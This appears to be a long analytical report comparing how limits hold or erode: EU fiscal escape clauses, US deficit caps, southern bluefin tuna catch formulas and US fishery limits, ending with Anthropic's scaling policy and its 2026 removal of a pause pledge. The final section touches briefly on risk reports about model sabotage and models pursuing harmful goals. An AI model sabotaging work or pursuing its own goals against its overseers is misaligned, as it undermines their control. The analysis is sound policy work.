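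Alonso and colleagues also estimated how quickly an overshoot fades. When a country exceeds its deficit limit, about 58% of the excess over its own long-run average remains the next year. An excess of 1.9% of GDP would shrink to 1.1% after one year, 0.6% after two and 0.2% after four. For debt, about 87% remains after a year, and a typical country has not returned to its average after ten years. That average may itself be above the limit.

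These figures don't prove that escape clauses caused the overspending, because nearly every country suffered the same shock and interest rates rose afterwards. But they do suggest that ending an escape clause does little by itself to bring spending down. Only about 40% of countries with budget rules had a mechanism in 2024 that sets out what a government must do after a breach, up from 4% in 2000. Acalin and colleagues estimate that a strong such mechanism lowers a government's borrowing costs by 0.3 to 0.75 percentage points, which suggests that lenders expect it to make a difference.

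The EU's limit also changed when it returned. Since 2024 each government has followed its own spending path for four years, or seven if it promises reforms and investment. The old debt rule required a country to remove a twentieth of its excess over 60% of GDP each year, so a debt of 140% had to fall by 4 points a year. Under the Compliance Tracker's version of the new rules, a fall of 1 point is enough. The new pace is much looser, but it may be easier to enforce because few high-debt countries had managed the old one.

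### Defence and energy since 2025

The EU's new fiscal rules include a national escape clause, which governments can use when exceptional circumstances outside their control have a major impact on their finances (Council of the EU, *Coordinated activation of the National Escape Clause*, 2025). In March 2025 the Commission invited all members to use it for defence, which would let them exceed their spending paths by up to 1.5% of GDP a year until 2028. The European Commission (2025) argued that using flexibility in a controlled and transparent way would support the credibility of the new rules. Finance ministers approved the first 15 requests that July (Euronews, 2025).

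Russia's invasion of Ukraine fits the wording of the clause, but it began two years before governments agreed on the rules. Ministers set Italy's spending path on 21 January 2025, and the Commission proposed the exception on 19 March. In those eight weeks, the new US administration cast doubt on its commitment to defend Europe. That was a new fact, but the clause would also have covered many others.

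A war in the Middle East pushed up energy prices from February 2026, and in May the Italian prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, asked for more room to spend on protecting households and businesses. In June the Commission offered part of what she wanted, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission to grant greater fiscal flexibility to certain EU countries*. Countries with the defence exception could use up to 0.3% of GDP a year, and up to 0.6% over three years, on measures such as subsidies for solar panels and electric vehicles. These measures reduce dependence on imported fuel too slowly to help much with a sudden rise in prices.

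Italy applied in September and became the 19th country to ask for the clause, according to Xinhua's *European Commission backs Italy's bid for defense, energy spending flexibility* (2026). Meloni wrote to ask for further flexibility a week before the Commission backed Italy's application, Eunews (2026) reported.

The European Fiscal Board (2026), which advises the EU on budget policy, criticised the extension to energy. It warned that granting exemptions whenever there is political pressure to spend more encourages the idea that budgets involve no trade-offs. Its chair, Pieter Hasekamp, in effect applied the first test when he said the board had accepted the defence exception because there was a clear emergency. Agence Europe's *European Fiscal Board criticises fiscal flexibility* reports that he found the case for energy less obvious.

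The second test isn't possible until after 2028. Adnkronos' *Ue, ok Ecofin a flessibilità Italia per la difesa e l'energia* gives the terms ministers approved for Italy. The government must report twice a year, and after 2028 the exception will cover only military equipment it has already ordered. If Italy uses the full allowance, the Commission projects that its 2028 deficit will be 1.1% of GDP higher than on the agreed path, and its debt 1.3% higher. Italy has promised to make up the difference in its next plan.

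Defence spending may not come back down, however. In *The implementation of national medium-term fiscal structural plans* (2026), the European Fiscal Board advised governments to prepare for permanently higher defence budgets before the exception runs out. A temporary exception can only postpone a decision about a permanent cost. The board also forecast a euro-area deficit of 3.5% of GDP in 2027 and found that most members had not yet fully reversed their pandemic spending.

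### American deficit targets and spending caps

In 1985 the US Congress passed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which set deficit targets that fell each year and reached zero in 1991. If the forecast deficit was more than $10 billion over the target, automatic spending cuts would follow. The act had escape clauses for war and recession.

The Supreme Court struck down the procedure for triggering the cuts in 1986. Congress repaired it in September 1987, but the same law raised the deficit targets and postponed the deadline for a balanced budget to 1993.

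| Fiscal year | 1985 target ($bn) | 1987 target ($bn) | Actual deficit ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 172 | – | 221 |
| 1987 | 144 | – | 150 |
| 1988 | 108 | 144 | 155 |
| 1989 | 72 | 136 | 153 |
| 1990 | 36 | 100 | 221 |
| 1991 | 0 | 64 | 269 |

Neither escape clause explains the new targets. The economy was growing, and the stock market crash of 1987 came three weeks after the president signed the law. The targets applied to forecast deficits, so an optimistic forecast was enough to avoid the cuts even if the actual deficit turned out much larger.

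In 1990 the automatic cuts for the coming year would have exceeded $80 billion. A recession had begun that summer, but Congress and President George H. W. Bush replaced the targets rather than just suspending them until it ended. The new rules capped the spending that Congress approves each year and required Congress to pay for new tax cuts and benefits. The 1985 targets therefore fail both tests.

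The new caps exempted emergency spending. The budget moved into surplus in 1998, and pressure to spend grew. Congress then classed $4.5 billion for the 2000 census as emergency spending, although the Constitution requires a census every ten years.

Congress set caps again in 2011, for the ten years to 2021. To push a committee of its members to agree on further savings, it also set lower caps that would apply if the committee failed. The committee did fail, and the lower caps took effect in 2013. Congress then raised them for two years at a time, in 2013, 2015, 2018 and 2019. The table shows the first year each of these laws covered.

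| Fiscal year | Original 2011 cap ($bn) | Lower cap ($bn) | Cap after the new law ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1,066 | 967 | 1,012 |
| 2016 | 1,107 | 1,016 | 1,067 |
| 2018 | 1,156 | 1,065 | 1,208 |
| 2020 | 1,208 | 1,118 | 1,288 |

The 2011 law already exempted war, disaster and emergency spending from the caps, so Congress didn't need to raise the caps to cover it. The parties instead agreed to spend more on defence in exchange for spending more on domestic programmes. All four increases fail the first test. From 2014 on, the lower caps never applied in full.

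Still, the increases in 2013 and 2015 restored about half of a cut that Congress had designed to be unpleasant, and spending stayed below the original caps. The 2018 and 2019 increases took spending above those caps, when unemployment was about 4% or lower.

### Whether the first numbers were right

Governments that change a limit often say, sometimes with good reason, that the original number was wrong. The EU's ceilings on deficits (3% of GDP) and debt (60% of GDP) are consistent with each other only at a particular rate of growth. If a government runs the same deficit every year as a share of GDP, its debt settles at roughly that deficit divided by the growth rate of GDP before adjusting for inflation. At 5% growth, which was common when governments chose the ceilings, a 3% deficit leads to debt of 60%. At 3% growth, it leads to debt of 100%, so a government could keep to the deficit ceiling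 for decades and still break the debt ceiling.

That is a reason to change one of the numbers, but not necessarily to loosen it. At 3% growth, a deficit ceiling of 1.8% would keep debt at 60%. Acalin and colleagues argue that the debt a country can safely carry varies between countries and over time, so a single fixed limit doesn't suit them all. They add that higher interest rates may have lowered the safe level, which would justify tighter limits in some places.

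The critics of Gramm-Rudman-Hollings had a stronger case. Congress doesn't control the deficit directly, since a recession raises it whatever lawmakers do. In 1990, Congress replaced the deficit targets with caps on spending that it does control, and it largely kept to the caps until the surpluses arrived. A strong economy also helped produce those surpluses.

If governments were only correcting mistakes, they would tighten their limits about as readily as they loosen them. They do sometimes tighten them, as the EU did in 2011 when it added a spending rule and a firmer debt rule, but by then a debt crisis had made borrowing expensive for several members. Between 2020 and 2024, more than two thirds of the countries with budget rules changed at least one of them, and Alonso and colleagues found that nearly half loosened their targets. Acalin and colleagues recommend reviewing debt limits every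 four or five years. With a fixed timetable, a government could correct a badly set limit before it was about to exceed it.

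## What kept some fishery limits binding

The countries that fish for southern bluefin tuna use a formula to recalculate their catch limit every three years, a year before the new limit takes effect. Since 2011 they have never set the limit above the formula's result. For two decades before that, they quarrelled over the limit, and some of their boats exceeded it without reporting the extra fish.

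### Two decades of dispute

Southern bluefin tuna sells for high prices in Japan. Catches peaked at about 80,000 tonnes a year in the early 1960s, according to Mongabay (2025). In 1989 Japan, Australia and New Zealand cut their combined limit to 11,750 tonnes, and in 1994 their treaty creating the Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT) came into force. The Commission decides unanimously, so any member could block a change to the limit.

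Japan thought the stock was recovering and wanted a higher limit, but Australia and New Zealand disagreed. After failing to persuade them to join an experimental fishing programme, Japan started one alone in 1998 and caught more than its last agreed share (Serdy 2016). The other two took Japan to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which in 1999 ordered all three to stop such fishing unless they agreed on it or counted the fish against their quotas. A year later, an arbitration panel decided it had no jurisdiction and lifted the order.

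With a management procedure, the members would no longer need to agree on one estimate of the stock. Their scientists simulated a range of tuna populations, from pessimistic to optimistic, and looked for a formula that worked acceptably in all of them. They chose one in 2005, and the Commission adopted it in principle. That October, though, the members failed to agree on a cut of about 30% for 2006, according to Japan for Sustainability's *No Agreement Reached on Southern Bluefin Tuna Catch Reduction* (2006). They agreed only to stay within 14,080 tonnes.

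Then it emerged that fleets had been under-reporting their catches for years. Japan found that its boats had exceeded their quota of 6,065 tonnes by 1,790 tonnes in 2005 alone (CCSBT, *Review of Japanese SBT Fisheries in the 2006 Fishing Season*, 2006). The scientists had tested their formula on simulated populations built partly from reported catches, so they could no longer be confident that it would work, and the Commission never used it. *Salvaged pearls* (2008), a paper on the episode, concludes that countries should agree on how to collect, share and verify data before they start developing a procedure.

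The members addressed catch measurement before they cut the limit. According to CCSBT, from April 2006 Japan gave each boat its own quota, required crews to tag every southern bluefin, and allowed landings at only eight ports, where government officials inspected every landing. Later that year the members cut the total limit to 11,810 tonnes and Japan's share to 3,000. In 2009 they cut the total by another fifth, to 9,449 tonnes. They negotiated both cuts without a formula.

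### The Bali and Cape Town procedures

By 2011 the scientists estimated that the spawning stock was at between 3% and 7% of its original size. That October the members adopted a new formula, the Bali Procedure, which aimed for a 70% chance of rebuilding the stock to 20% of its original size by 2035. *A scientific alternative to moratoria for rebuilding depleted international tuna stocks* (Hillary, Preece and colleagues, 2016) describes the procedure as an alternative to closing the fishery. CCSBT's *Resolution on the Adoption of a Management Procedure* (2011) required members to base the limit on the formula's result unless they decided otherwise based on information the formula did not already use. Any change to the limit had to be between 100 and 3,000 tonnes.

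The formula depended on an aerial survey of young fish that ended in 2017 (Takahashi, Tsuda and Itoh 2025, *Adaptive management for southern bluefin tuna*). The members therefore replaced the formula in 2019 with the Cape Town Procedure, which they have used to set limits from 2021 on. The new procedure keeps the 3,000-tonne restriction and adds a further target of a 50% chance that the stock reaches 30% of its original size by 2035.

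The Cape Town formula multiplies the current limit by a factor built from three sources of data:

new limit = current limit × (1 + catch-rate term + close-kin term) × young-fish multiplier

CCSBT's *Total Allowable Catch and its Allocation* (2025) lists the scientists' 2025 inputs, and the Commission's technical specification explains the data.

- The young-fish multiplier comes from gene tagging. Scientists take tissue from live two-year-old fish, release them, and look for the same DNA in the catch a year later. The fewer matches they find, the more fish there must be. In 2017 they sampled 6,480 fish, checked 11,932 the next year and found 67 matches, which gives 6,480 × 11,932 ÷ 67, or about 1.15 million fish. The recent average in 2025 was about 1.83 million. Anything between 1 and 2.6 million leaves the limit alone, so the multiplier was 1.
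- The catch-rate term reflects how many fish Japanese longline boats catch for a given effort. The four-year average was 1.99, about 40% above the level of 1.42 at which the term starts to raise the limit. The formula counts nine tenths of that excess, which gives 0.361.
- The close-kin term reflects the trend in the number of adults, which scientists estimate by finding parents, offspring and half-siblings among thousands of tissue samples. It came to 0.008.

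The factor was therefore 1.37, which would have raised the limit of 20,647 tonnes by 7,633 tonnes. The restriction on changes cut the increase to 3,000 tonnes, making the new limit 23,647 tonnes a year.

The same restriction would slow a cut. If the average number of young fish fell to 0.8 million and the other terms were zero, the formula would multiply a limit of 20,647 tonnes by 0.72, reducing it by about 5,900 tonnes, but the members would have to cut only 3,000 tonnes for the next three years.

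| Years | Limit (tonnes) | Change from previous limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2011 | 9,449 | |
| 2012 | 10,449 | +1,000 |
| 2013 | 10,949 | +500 |
| 2014 | 12,449 | +1,500 |
| 2015–2017 | 14,647 | +2,198 |
| 2018–2020 | 17,647 | +3,000 |
| 2021–2023 | 17,647 | 0 |
| 2024–2026 | 20,647 | +3,000 |
| 2027–2029 | 23,647 | +3,000 |

The members agreed to each of the last two increases a year late. They were due to set the 2024 to 2026 limit in 2022 but waited until 2023, and CCSBT (2023) warned that another delay would leave them with no agreed limit for the coming year. They were due to set the 2027 limit in 2025 and did so in October 2026. Neither delay caused a gap between limits, because each limit is calculated a year before it is used. But an old limit does not carry over automatically, so a member could still leave the fishery without one by withholding its agreement for long enough.

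The southern bluefin tuna stock has grown from about 5% of its original size in 2010 to 20% in 2020 and 28% (range 21 to 37%) in 2026. CCSBT now expects it to reach the 30% target by 2028, seven years early. Spencer Roberts, a marine ecologist at the University of Miami, told Mongabay that a top predator at less than a quarter of its historic numbers was not a success story. He was criticizing the target the members chose, not whether they kept to the limit.

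### Exceptional circumstances, step by step

Scientists tested the formula under a range of simulated conditions, and it may give a bad answer outside that range. CCSBT's *Metarules for the Cape Town Procedure* describes what happens in that case.

1. Every year the Commission's scientific committee reviews the state of the stock, the data that feed the formula, the way the fleets fish and whether they caught more than the recommended limit. Every three years it also carries out a full stock assessment, in a different year from the one in which it runs the formula.
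2. It decides whether anything falls outside the conditions of the original tests. Examples are a catch rate or an estimate of young fish outside the range that covered 95% of simulated results, important new knowledge about the species, or gaps in the data that make the calculation impossible.
3. If it finds exceptional circumstances, it judges how severe they are. It can advise members to keep the limit and collect more data, or to review the formula.
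4. If the limit looks dangerously high, the formula's figure becomes a maximum, and an urgent new assessment determines the smallest acceptable cut. If the limit looks too low, the formula's figure can become a minimum.
5. The members consider the advice and decide.

The rules are "not a mechanism for making small adjustments". They give examples of exceptional circumstances but no complete list. Scientists at a workshop reported in CCSBT (2005) had concluded that a clear decision process with a deadline mattered more than trying to define every possible emergency in advance. EU budget rules also define emergencies loosely, but they let finance ministers decide whether to grant relief that they or their colleagues request. Under the fishery rules, scientists have to find the evidence before the members discuss it.

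The scientists have found exceptional circumstances several times, some good for the stock and some bad, but have never recommended changing the formula's figure. In 2012 the aerial survey found very few young fish, a result at the edge of the range covered by the simulations. The scientists advised against a cut because the formula had coped with low numbers in testing.

The members caused the 2025 case themselves by reducing funding for gene tagging in 2024 and then changing the programme. Preece, Davies and Hillary (2025), in *Evaluation of exceptional circumstances*, classed this as exceptional but advised keeping the limits, because the stock was in no immediate danger. They said the members would need a new formula if the changes continued. That October the members restored full funding, but only for 2026. Countries that have bound themselves to a formula can weaken it without a vote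 on the limit by not paying for the data.

In 2026 the scientists found that the catch rate for 2025 was exceptionally high. They judged the risk to the stock to be low because the trend was upward, and kept their advice of 23,647 tonnes. This reasoning is open to question, because Preece and colleagues had pointed out a year earlier that Japanese boats were fishing in fewer and fewer places, and that the index uses estimates for the unfished areas, some of them very high. If the index is too high, the upward trend is partly an error, and that index accounts for nearly all of the increase. But the full assessment in 2026 also found that the stock had grown, and the 3,000-tonne restriction had already removed more than half of the rise that the catch rate would have produced.

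### Discretion, shares and repayment

Since 2021 the Commission's rules have let members, before deciding on a limit, consider data from Japan's sashimi market and Australian tuna ranches that can help show whether fleets are under-reporting. The Pew Charitable Trusts, which sends observers to the meetings, thinks this could let political and commercial pressure influence the limit, and wants the members to adopt the formula's result automatically. The members did not discuss the proposal at their 2025 meeting. Glen Holmes of Pew told Mongabay that in practice the members have so far used the formula's figures.

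The case for some discretion is that the procedure agreed in 2005 rested on false catch data, which automatic adoption would have turned into limits. Members could address this by checking the data before the limit is calculated, as the scientists already do, instead of renegotiating the limit afterward. Automatic adoption would also remove the risk that delay leaves the fishery without a limit.

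Each member of the Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT) has a fixed percentage of the total allowable catch, so a country knows when it has caught too much. Indonesia exceeded its limit by a total of 457 tonnes in 2019 and 2020, according to CCSBT (2021), and agreed to give up about 91 tonnes a year from 2022 to 2026. The members also granted it a temporary exception of 130 tonnes a year. They took this tonnage out of all the national shares, so the total did not rise. They also made the exception subject to a yearly compliance review, set it to expire in 2026 and recorded that it set no precedent.

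At the October 2025 meeting, Indonesia asked for at least 3,000 tonnes a year. Its existing share of the new limit would have given it 1,366. Indonesia argued that the system was unfair to developing countries, while Japan thought shares should depend mainly on each member's contribution to managing the stock. Indonesia did not get the increase and said it would evaluate its participation in the Commission. A year later, the members agreed on shares for 2027 to 2029 and amended the rules for dividing the catch.

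Total catches have stayed near or below the limit. CCSBT's *Secretariat Review of Catches* (2022) shows that the fleets caught 17,703 tonnes in 2021 against a limit of 17,647. That was 0.3% above the limit, before counting unused quota that members may carry over. In 2025 the reported catch was 18,891 tonnes, 8.5% below the limit.

### American catch limits

In the United States, eight regional councils propose the rules for fishing in federal waters. In 2006, Congress amended the main fisheries law to bar councils from setting catch limits above the figures their scientific committees recommend. The National Marine Fisheries Service, which approves and enforces the limits, describes three levels in its *Update on 2021-2022 Harvest Specifications and Management Measures* (2020). The overfishing limit is the catch at which there is an even chance that fishing is too heavy. The scientists recommend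 a figure no higher than that, usually leaving a wider margin when they are less certain. The council then sets the catch limit at or below the scientists' figure.

Suppose the overfishing limit is 1,000 tonnes and the scientists recommend 850. Fishers can lobby the council to set the catch limit at 850 instead of 700, but the council has no power to set it at 900. EU ministers who received the same advice could agree on 900, or 1,100.

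The limits took effect for most stocks in 2010 and 2011. NMFS's annual reports to Congress listed 41 stocks as subject to overfishing in 2007, or 17% of those whose status was known. The share was still 16% in 2010, fell to 10% by 2012 and was 6% in 2023, when 21 stocks were on the list. The timing supports the law's defenders. Part of the fall in the percentage came from assessing more stocks, but that cannot explain why the number subject to overfishing also fell by about half.

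Many of the limits did not restrict fishers. On the Pacific coast, boats caught less than half the limit for 19 groundfish stocks in each of the four years to 2019. When a limit there did restrict fishing, managers often had to decide case by case how to respond. Whiting boats must stop automatically when they reach their allocation, but most of the other measures had no automatic trigger. In 2018 and 2019 the catch of shortbelly rockfish exceeded its limit. Fishers worried that NMFS would close a fishery, so in September 2019 the council considered raising the next year's limit. The law allowed that, provided the new limit stayed within the scientists' figure.

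### Red snapper

Managers can't count every fish that thousands of private anglers take home, so they estimate how fast the anglers will reach their limit and set the length of the season to match. In 2017, they set the federal red snapper season for private anglers in the Gulf of Mexico at three days. States had allowed much longer seasons in their own waters, and fish caught there counted towards the same limit.

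In June 2017 the US Commerce Department, which oversees NMFS, added 39 days to the federal season, and the Gulf states agreed to shorten their own seasons in return. The government acknowledged in its official notice that anglers would go well over their catch limit. Because it changed only the season, which was supposed to keep anglers within the limit, it never had to raise the limit itself or ask the scientists for a higher figure. Two conservation groups sued over the extension.

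For 2018 and 2019, NMFS gave the five Gulf states exempted fishing permits, which release their holders from some federal rules, often for research. Each state could set its own season for private anglers but had to keep them within an assigned share of the catch. The permits were exceptions too, but unlike the extra days in 2017, they came with a limit for each state. The arrangement became permanent in 2020.

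The same device has since spread to the Atlantic coast. Federal managers opened the recreational red snapper season there for two days in 2025, and Florida applied for a permit to run a 39-day season in 2026. Georgia and the Carolinas also applied. Longer seasons can stay within a catch limit if states count the fish well and close the season in time. That is harder with red snapper than with most species, because many of the fish that anglers release die.

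The council for the mid-Atlantic states loosened the tie between seasons and limits by a different method. In June 2022 it approved a formula that sets recreational rules for summer flounder, scup and black sea bass based on recent catches and stock size. A council official told scientists that the rules would not change when the catch limit did, according to the Marine Fish Conservation Network, an advocacy group that opposed the formula. A panel of the council's scientists warned that the formula could increase the risk of overfishing, although they lacked the information to test it properly. NMFS's regional office had pressed the council to act and threatened to make its own changes if it did not. This formula was agreed in advance, like the bluefin one, but it may make the limit easier to exceed.

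### The two-million-tonne cap off Alaska

In the Bering Sea and around the Aleutian Islands, one cap covers all groundfish, including pollock, cod and flatfish. The regional council set it at 2 million tonnes in the 1980s, and Congress wrote it into law in 2004. It applies in addition to the scientists' limits for each stock. In 2024 the scientists would have allowed about 2.3 million tonnes of eastern Bering Sea pollock alone. The council set the pollock limit at 1.3 million to leave room for the other species.

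In bad years, the limits on individual stocks constrain the catch. When the pollock stock shrank, the council cut the 2009 pollock limit to 815,000 tonnes, the most its scientists would allow, and the total for all species fell well below the cap.

Raising the cap now takes an act of Congress, so the council cannot grant an exception at its annual meeting. The cap also sets the fleets against each other, since an extra tonne of pollock means a tonne less of someone's cod or flatfish. To lobby together for a higher cap, the fleets would first have to agree on how to divide the gain. They already know their shares under the current one. A 1998 law divided the pollock catch between groups of vessels and plants, which ended the race to catch fish first, and a 2008 programme gave shares of several other species to a fleet of factory trawlers. Observers ride on most of the large trawlers, so the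 catch figures are hard to falsify.

Since 2014 the fleets have also been able to exchange unused quota of one flatfish species for quota of another, as long as they stay within the cap and the scientists' limit for each species. A cap that stopped boats from fishing whenever one species ran short would have faced more opposition.

The industry may also profit from keeping the cap. Selling much more pollock would lower the price, and buyers value a fishery with a reputation for restraint. The sceptical view that limits last only while they are profitable therefore explains the Alaska case about as well as the legal design does.

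### The features compared

| Feature | Southern bluefin tuna since 2011 | US regional catch limits | Bering Sea and Aleutian Islands cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the number | A formula, then the members by unanimous decision | The council, at or below the scientists' figure | Congress |
| Does the limit stay if nobody acts? | No, it expires after three years | Usually, until a new rule replaces it | Yes |
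| Burden of proof for an exception | Scientists must find evidence that conditions are outside the tested range | No exception above the scientists' figure, but officials can loosen seasons | Supporters must get a new law passed |
| Measured catch | Inspected and documented, with some remaining doubts | Good for many commercial fleets, poor for anglers | Good, with observers on most large trawlers |
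| Settled shares | Yes, though members renegotiated them in 2026 | In some fisheries | Yes, for pollock and several other species |
| Override cost | Repayment of excess catch, and a dispute with every other member | Lawsuits, and for some stocks a lower limit the next year | The effort of changing a law, and perhaps lower prices |

No fishery in the table has every feature in its strongest form, so no feature can be strictly necessary in that form. The bluefin limit has no default, but the year's lead time has partly made up for that.

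### How much a few successes can prove

Limits that held can't show on their own why they held, since failed limits may have had the same features. Indian Ocean skipjack also had a formula, and its limit also rose, yet the fleets exceeded it for six years while no country had a share of its own, so a formula is probably not enough. Before 2006, southern bluefin had national shares but no reliable count of the catch, and boats overfished. American anglers and commercial fleets fish under the same 2006 law, and the best-known way around it appeared where catches were hardest to measure and the states had not settled their shares. These comparisons suggest that measured catch and settled shares matter more than a formula alone. Methyl bromide suggests that putting the burden of proof on applicants also helps, though cheaper substitutes were appearing at the same time.

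The comparisons are still rough. The bluefin members are few, sell mostly to one country, and had just watched the stock fall to about 5% of its original size. Any of these could have made them more careful. They also began cutting the catch in 2006, five years before they had a working formula.

The formula has also never required the members to catch less. The limit is now two and a half times its 2011 level, and the hardest thing they have had to accept is a smaller increase than the data suggested. Giving up more than 4,600 tonnes a year from 2027 is real restraint, but it is a weaker test than the one the whaling countries failed in 1964, when they would have had to halve their catch.

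A serious cut is now most likely to come from the gene-tagging estimate of young fish. The formula becomes much less sensitive to catch rates once the estimated adult stock passes its target. A catch rate 40% above the threshold added 36% to the limit in 2025, but would add about 0.2% once the stock is past the target. The young-fish multiplier does not weaken in this way, so a run of poor spawning years could still reduce the limit by 3,000 tonnes. The members decide each year whether to pay for the tagging programme that would detect such a run.

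## Anthropic's pause commitment and its removal

For southern bluefin tuna, scientists run the formula, inspectors count the fish and governments adopt the catch limit. An AI company that limits its own models does all three jobs itself. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first policy of this kind in 2023. The policy's best-known promise was to pause if Anthropic's models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Anthropic removed that promise in February 2026, before it ever had to pause.

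### The 2023 policy

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) aimed to prevent AI models from directly causing catastrophes, meaning thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), a system adapted from laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic placed its own models at ASL-2 because the information they could give about weapons was too unreliable to be useful. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it passed half of a set of tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours, such as finding and exploiting a security flaw in a server.

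Each level had two sets of safeguards. Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to secure the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft by non-state attackers such as criminals. Before anyone could use the model, experts had to have tried and failed to get dangerous help from it. If the company could build a more capable model before these safeguards were ready, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". It also promised to plan its finances so it could afford a pause.

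Anthropic tied its tests to growth in effective compute so that a model would not pass a threshold unnoticed during training. Effective compute is roughly the training compute a model would have needed if nobody had improved the methods. Doubling both the number of training operations and the efficiency of the methods quadruples effective compute. Anthropic would test after every fourfold increase. It would also test every three months, because people keep finding ways to get better performance from a finished model.

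Anthropic aimed to design tests that gave a warning while a model was still a factor of six below the real threshold. In the worst case, a model just below the warning level would grow fourfold before its next test, which would still leave it a factor of 1.5 below the real threshold.

If a test gave a warning and the next level's safeguards weren't ready, the company had to follow these steps:

1. Pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious.
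2. If it had, write a new test and update the policy before continuing.
3. If it hadn't, resume only after putting the safeguards in place.
4. If the model had already passed the real threshold, lock down its weights and decide whether to delete them.

The second step offered a way out of the pause, because the company that wanted to resume training would also judge whether its own test had been too strict.

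### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, xAI, Samsung Electronics and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, made a similar pledge at a summit in Seoul. According to the UK government, each company would publish a safety framework explaining which risks it considered intolerable. In the most extreme circumstances, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep the risks below its thresholds. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), makes this the last resort in a list of steps for dealing with a dangerous model. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

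The pledge to stop makes no exception for what rivals do. But each company chose its own thresholds, so it could keep the pledge by setting them above anything its models could do, or by moving them later. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the AI policy research group GovAI, reports that 11 companies besides Anthropic had adopted safety frameworks by early 2026, and that lawmakers in California, New York and the EU have built on these frameworks.

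### Changes from 2024 to 2025

Anthropic revised its policy eight times between October 2024 and July 2026.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Six months between tests instead of three; no fixed safety buffer; a threshold for AI research; a broader escape clause |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Two separate AI research thresholds; a new weapons threshold; no more promise to define each level's tests one level ahead |
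| 2.2 | May 2025 | Narrower security standard |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | No pause pledge; one AI research threshold; risk reports and a roadmap |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Confirmation that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Power for an outside trust to request external reviews |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | New definition of the AI research threshold; full risk reports for fewer staff |

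Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) explains that Anthropic lengthened the testing interval because testing every three months had pushed its teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly. On its policy updates page, Anthropic admitted that it had finished its latest tests three days late and that some of them lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

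In the same revision, Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer because it couldn't predict one with confidence. It had informally estimated that improvements made after training were worth a threefold increase in effective compute each year, or about 1.3-fold in three months and 1.7-fold in six. If a model had also gained almost fourfold from further training since its last test, it would be, roughly, at most 5.3 times ahead of that test under the old three-month interval, which is within the sixfold buffer. Under the new six-month interval, it could be 6.9 times ahead. The company's responsible scaling officer, who oversees the policy, could still order an earlier test.

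The 2024 version was stricter in placing the burden of proof on the company. If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was well short of a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. It would then pause training any equally capable model until its security met the ASL-3 standard.

In May 2025 Anthropic rewrote a footnote to narrow the range of attackers that standard had to stop. The footnote had exempted only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, but now exempted all sophisticated insiders and everyone whom a state had compromised. Anthropic argued that would-be bioweapon makers were more likely to get past a model's safeguards than to steal its weights, and that few employees were capable of such a theft. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewrite of the policy, has instead said he thinks stopping sophisticated employees with authorised access would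 have been unrealistic in the time available. That reason alone would not make the protection safe to leave out.

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time in the same month. The timing doesn't show whether the narrower standard made that easier.

### Two escape clauses

The pledge was always conditional. Anthropic's board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in the company's governance. The first two versions of the policy also contained escape clauses.

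The 2023 clause covered an "extreme emergency". Anthropic's example was a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe unless stopped, where AI could help with the defence. In that case, Anthropic wrote, "we could envisage a substantial loosening of these restrictions as an emergency response". It would act only in consultation with governments and would publish its case as far as possible.

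The 2024 version had a competitor clause, which lets a company relax its requirements if rivals don't meet similar ones. OpenAI's framework has one too. Anthropic's applied if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that the extra risk it added would then be small, so "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". If it did, it would acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and press the US government to act.

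Anthropic could use the second clause if a rival was careless, without the looming catastrophe or the government consultation that the first clause had required. It had also changed its mind about whether rivals' conduct mattered. In 2023 it had refused to consider other companies' language models when judging the risk from its own, because doing so could start a race to the bottom.

The condition was easy to miss in Anthropic's public statements. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* described the policy as protocols the company was "unilaterally adopting", and called the pause perhaps the policy's most notable feature. In 2024 Anthropic put the competitor clause in a footnote. Williams and Freund conclude that all of Anthropic's commitments were conditional in principle before it removed the pause.

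### February 2026

By then Anthropic was close to a threshold it called AI R&D-4. A model would cross it if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic would then have to explain how it had reduced the risk of its models pursuing harmful goals of their own.

On 10 February Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised when it released the previous model. Under the burden of proof Anthropic had set itself in 2024, growing doubt alone could have triggered the requirements.

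Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped the pause pledge. It also replaced the company's two AI research thresholds with one, which a model would cross if it could compress two years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 rate into one year. Anthropic had estimated that effective compute grew about 35-fold a year in that period, so the new threshold implied roughly 1,000-fold growth (35 × 35) in a year, which had been its measure for the higher of the two old thresholds. The new policy turned the explanation required at the lower threshold into a recommendation to the whole industry.

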